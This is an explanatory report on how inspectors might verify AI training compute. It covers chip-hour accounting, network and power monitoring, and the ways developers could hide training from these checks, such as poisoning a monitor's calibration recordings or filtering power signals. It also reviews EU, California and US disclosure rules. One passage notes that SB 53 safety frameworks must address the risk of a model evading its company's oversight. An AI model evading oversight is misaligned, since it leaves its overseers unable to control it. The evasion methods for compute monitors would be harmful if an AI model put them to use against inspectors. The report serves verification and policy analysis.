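Network measurements can help distinguish training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests). Chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips doing inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing code. At 40 per cent of its top speed, a group of 128 H100s would take about 226 days to perform 10²⁴ operations and more than six years to perform 10²⁵. This restriction would stop working if developers learned to train efficiently over slow connections.

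Power meters can show that chips are idle. Koopmanschap and Barten would have inspectors switch off any chips whose work they could not verify and confirm that the chips stayed off.

A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Inspectors might be able to explain 97 per cent of them:

| Use | Share of the year | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training, confirmed by repeating parts of it | 50% | 438 |
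| Declared inference, confirmed by network and power measurements | 40% | 350 |
| Switched off, confirmed by power meters | 7% | 61 |
| Unexplained | 3% | 26 |

### What 3 per cent of a year could train

Suppose the chips are H100s with 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed in practice. The unexplained time then converts as follows:

- 3% of a year ≈ 946,000 seconds
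- 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 946,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times a limit of 10²⁵. The developer could do this much computation by using 3,000 of the chips all year or the whole site for 11 days. The whole site would reach the limit in about three days.

| Limit on one training run | Largest share of the site's year that inspectors can leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.08% |
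| 10²⁵ operations | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79% |

A state could also combine unexplained time from several sites. If ten sites of this size each left 0.8 per cent unexplained, together they could perform ten times as much computation as the limit allows. Shavit therefore suggests treating all owners as one. For 20 million H100s, the unexplained share would have to be below 0.004 per cent to rule out a single run of 10²⁵ operations, which seems unachievable.

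An unexplained 3 per cent would not prove cheating, because jobs crash, engineers run tests and records go missing. Inspectors would have to decide how much to tolerate, as with an inventory difference in a plutonium account.

The other 97 per cent may not be fully explained either. Inspectors can confirm that a declared run took place and still be wrong about how long it needed. Suppose the developer says that the declared training took half the year at 40 per cent utilisation, but the chips really achieved 50 per cent. The run would have needed only four-fifths of that time, leaving a tenth of the year for secret work. At 50 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, about four times as many as in the unexplained 3 per cent.

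Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, and that about 50 per cent is common in training. They suggest assuming that declared work ran as efficiently as possible, and counting the remaining time as unexplained. This would prevent a developer from hiding undeclared work by claiming low utilisation, but an honest developer with inefficient software might fail the test. Inspectors could help honest developers improve their software, though that would mean sharing technology with a rival.

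Counting operations directly has a similar weakness. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, according to Scher and Thiergart. A developer could claim that the extra operations were repeats when some of them had trained another model.

### Training disguised as permitted work

A developer could also train a secret model on chips that it says are doing inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the electric current flowing into a chip would reveal this. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling). The monitor raised an alarm when the current looked different from those recordings.

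The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is a strong result for a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson reports that two earlier monitors that learned from such examples reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. But one of them detected only 43 per cent of training when it was disguised in a way its examples did not include.

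The test used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than today's leading models. At the false alarm rate Kimpson measured, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips and ignore most individual alarms.

An operator could also defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the permitted work. Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all the training in a run where training and inference shared the chip, without showing any sign of a fault. It still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, so testing it with ordinary training didn't expose the problem. Inspectors would therefore need to control what runs on the chip while they make the recordings.

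*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a cheaper arrangement, with one meter for a whole data centre. Training repeats the same steps, so power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, in one example about 0.9 times a second. But equipment between the chips and the meter could filter out that rhythm and leave the rest of the signal unchanged. Inspectors would therefore also have to examine the power supplies and any energy storage.

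### Models that need little or no new training

Even a perfect account of large training runs would miss many models. A developer could train either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from scratch without reaching a limit of 10²⁵ operations. Training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, according to Scher and colleagues.

Starting from an existing model takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 5 × 10²² operations, or 1 per cent of what it took to train gpt-oss-120B. Their proposed agreement would require approval for a run of that size, but inspectors would have no measurements from those chips to show that it had happened.

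Shavit's system has the same gap, and he acknowledges that further training of an existing model could cause substantial harm. Scher and Thiergart also expect much of the danger to come from further training and use of existing models. An agreement could add the operations used for further training to those used to train the original model, but inspectors would have to know which model the developer started from.

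Someone who steals a model does not have to train it. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights inside secure data centres and monitoring the data that leaves. A 2-terabyte file would take about 27 minutes to transfer out at 10 gigabits a second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit a second. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying out drives. These measures would not recover a copy that had already left, and a state could run that copy on chips it had declared for ordinary inference.

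The accounting would also miss models trained before it began. A reactor's graphite retains evidence of past plutonium production, but chips keep no comparable record of past calculations unless someone arranged to save one. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whatever business records survived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing cloud companies' allocation logs, bills and usage figures. The companies would need to share information, because a customer could divide its work among several of them.

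Even if inspectors could explain every second of computing at the declared sites, they would still miss a run on a hidden cluster.

### What developers must disclose today

The European Union, California and the US federal government seek information about advanced models, but none requires companies to list every model they have trained.

The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk". Under the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that they will meet it. They can know this before training ends because they allocate the computing in advance, according to the official explanation reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

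The Commission can also act on its own initiative to classify a model as posing systemic risk, as DATUREX's *Art. 52 AI Act* explains. This is the closest any of the three comes to a check for completeness, but the Commission would first have to learn that the model existed.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that it remains unclear whether the Act covers general-purpose models that a company uses only internally.

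California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, addresses internal use directly. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) says must cover extensive internal use and the risk that a model will evade the company's own oversight. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

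Developers submit these summaries confidentially, according to the legal database Counsel Stack, so outsiders cannot compare them with other evidence. The bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Office receives summaries of risk, not an inventory of models, and the law does not require anyone to check that the summaries cover every model. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, and their reports might reveal a model that a company left out.

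The federal arrangement dates from June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

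PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models before the framework was in place, and pressed OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials look for models that companies have not brought to them.

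| Rules | Do they cover models kept inside a company? | Who checks that none are missing? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear | The Commission can act on its own initiative if it learns of a model |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, through safety frameworks and risk summaries | Nobody has a duty to check |
| US federal framework | The order concentrates on access before release | Unknown, because the framework is secret |

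### Models that companies have not released

How a declaration treats internal models matters because they may be the most capable ones. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

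A list of the two companies' public products would therefore leave out their strongest models. If the companies kept more models internal, duties that begin when a model is released would cover an even smaller share of their models. The report does not show that either company broke a disclosure rule. California may have received risk summaries that cover the unreleased models, but the public cannot find out because the summaries are confidential.

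Axios got the information from people who knew about the models, and inspectors might have to learn of undeclared models the same way. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Everyone selected would go, so a visit would not identify an employee as a whistleblower. An employee who had never heard of a secret model might still know that a group of chips had been busy during a week when the company had declared them idle.
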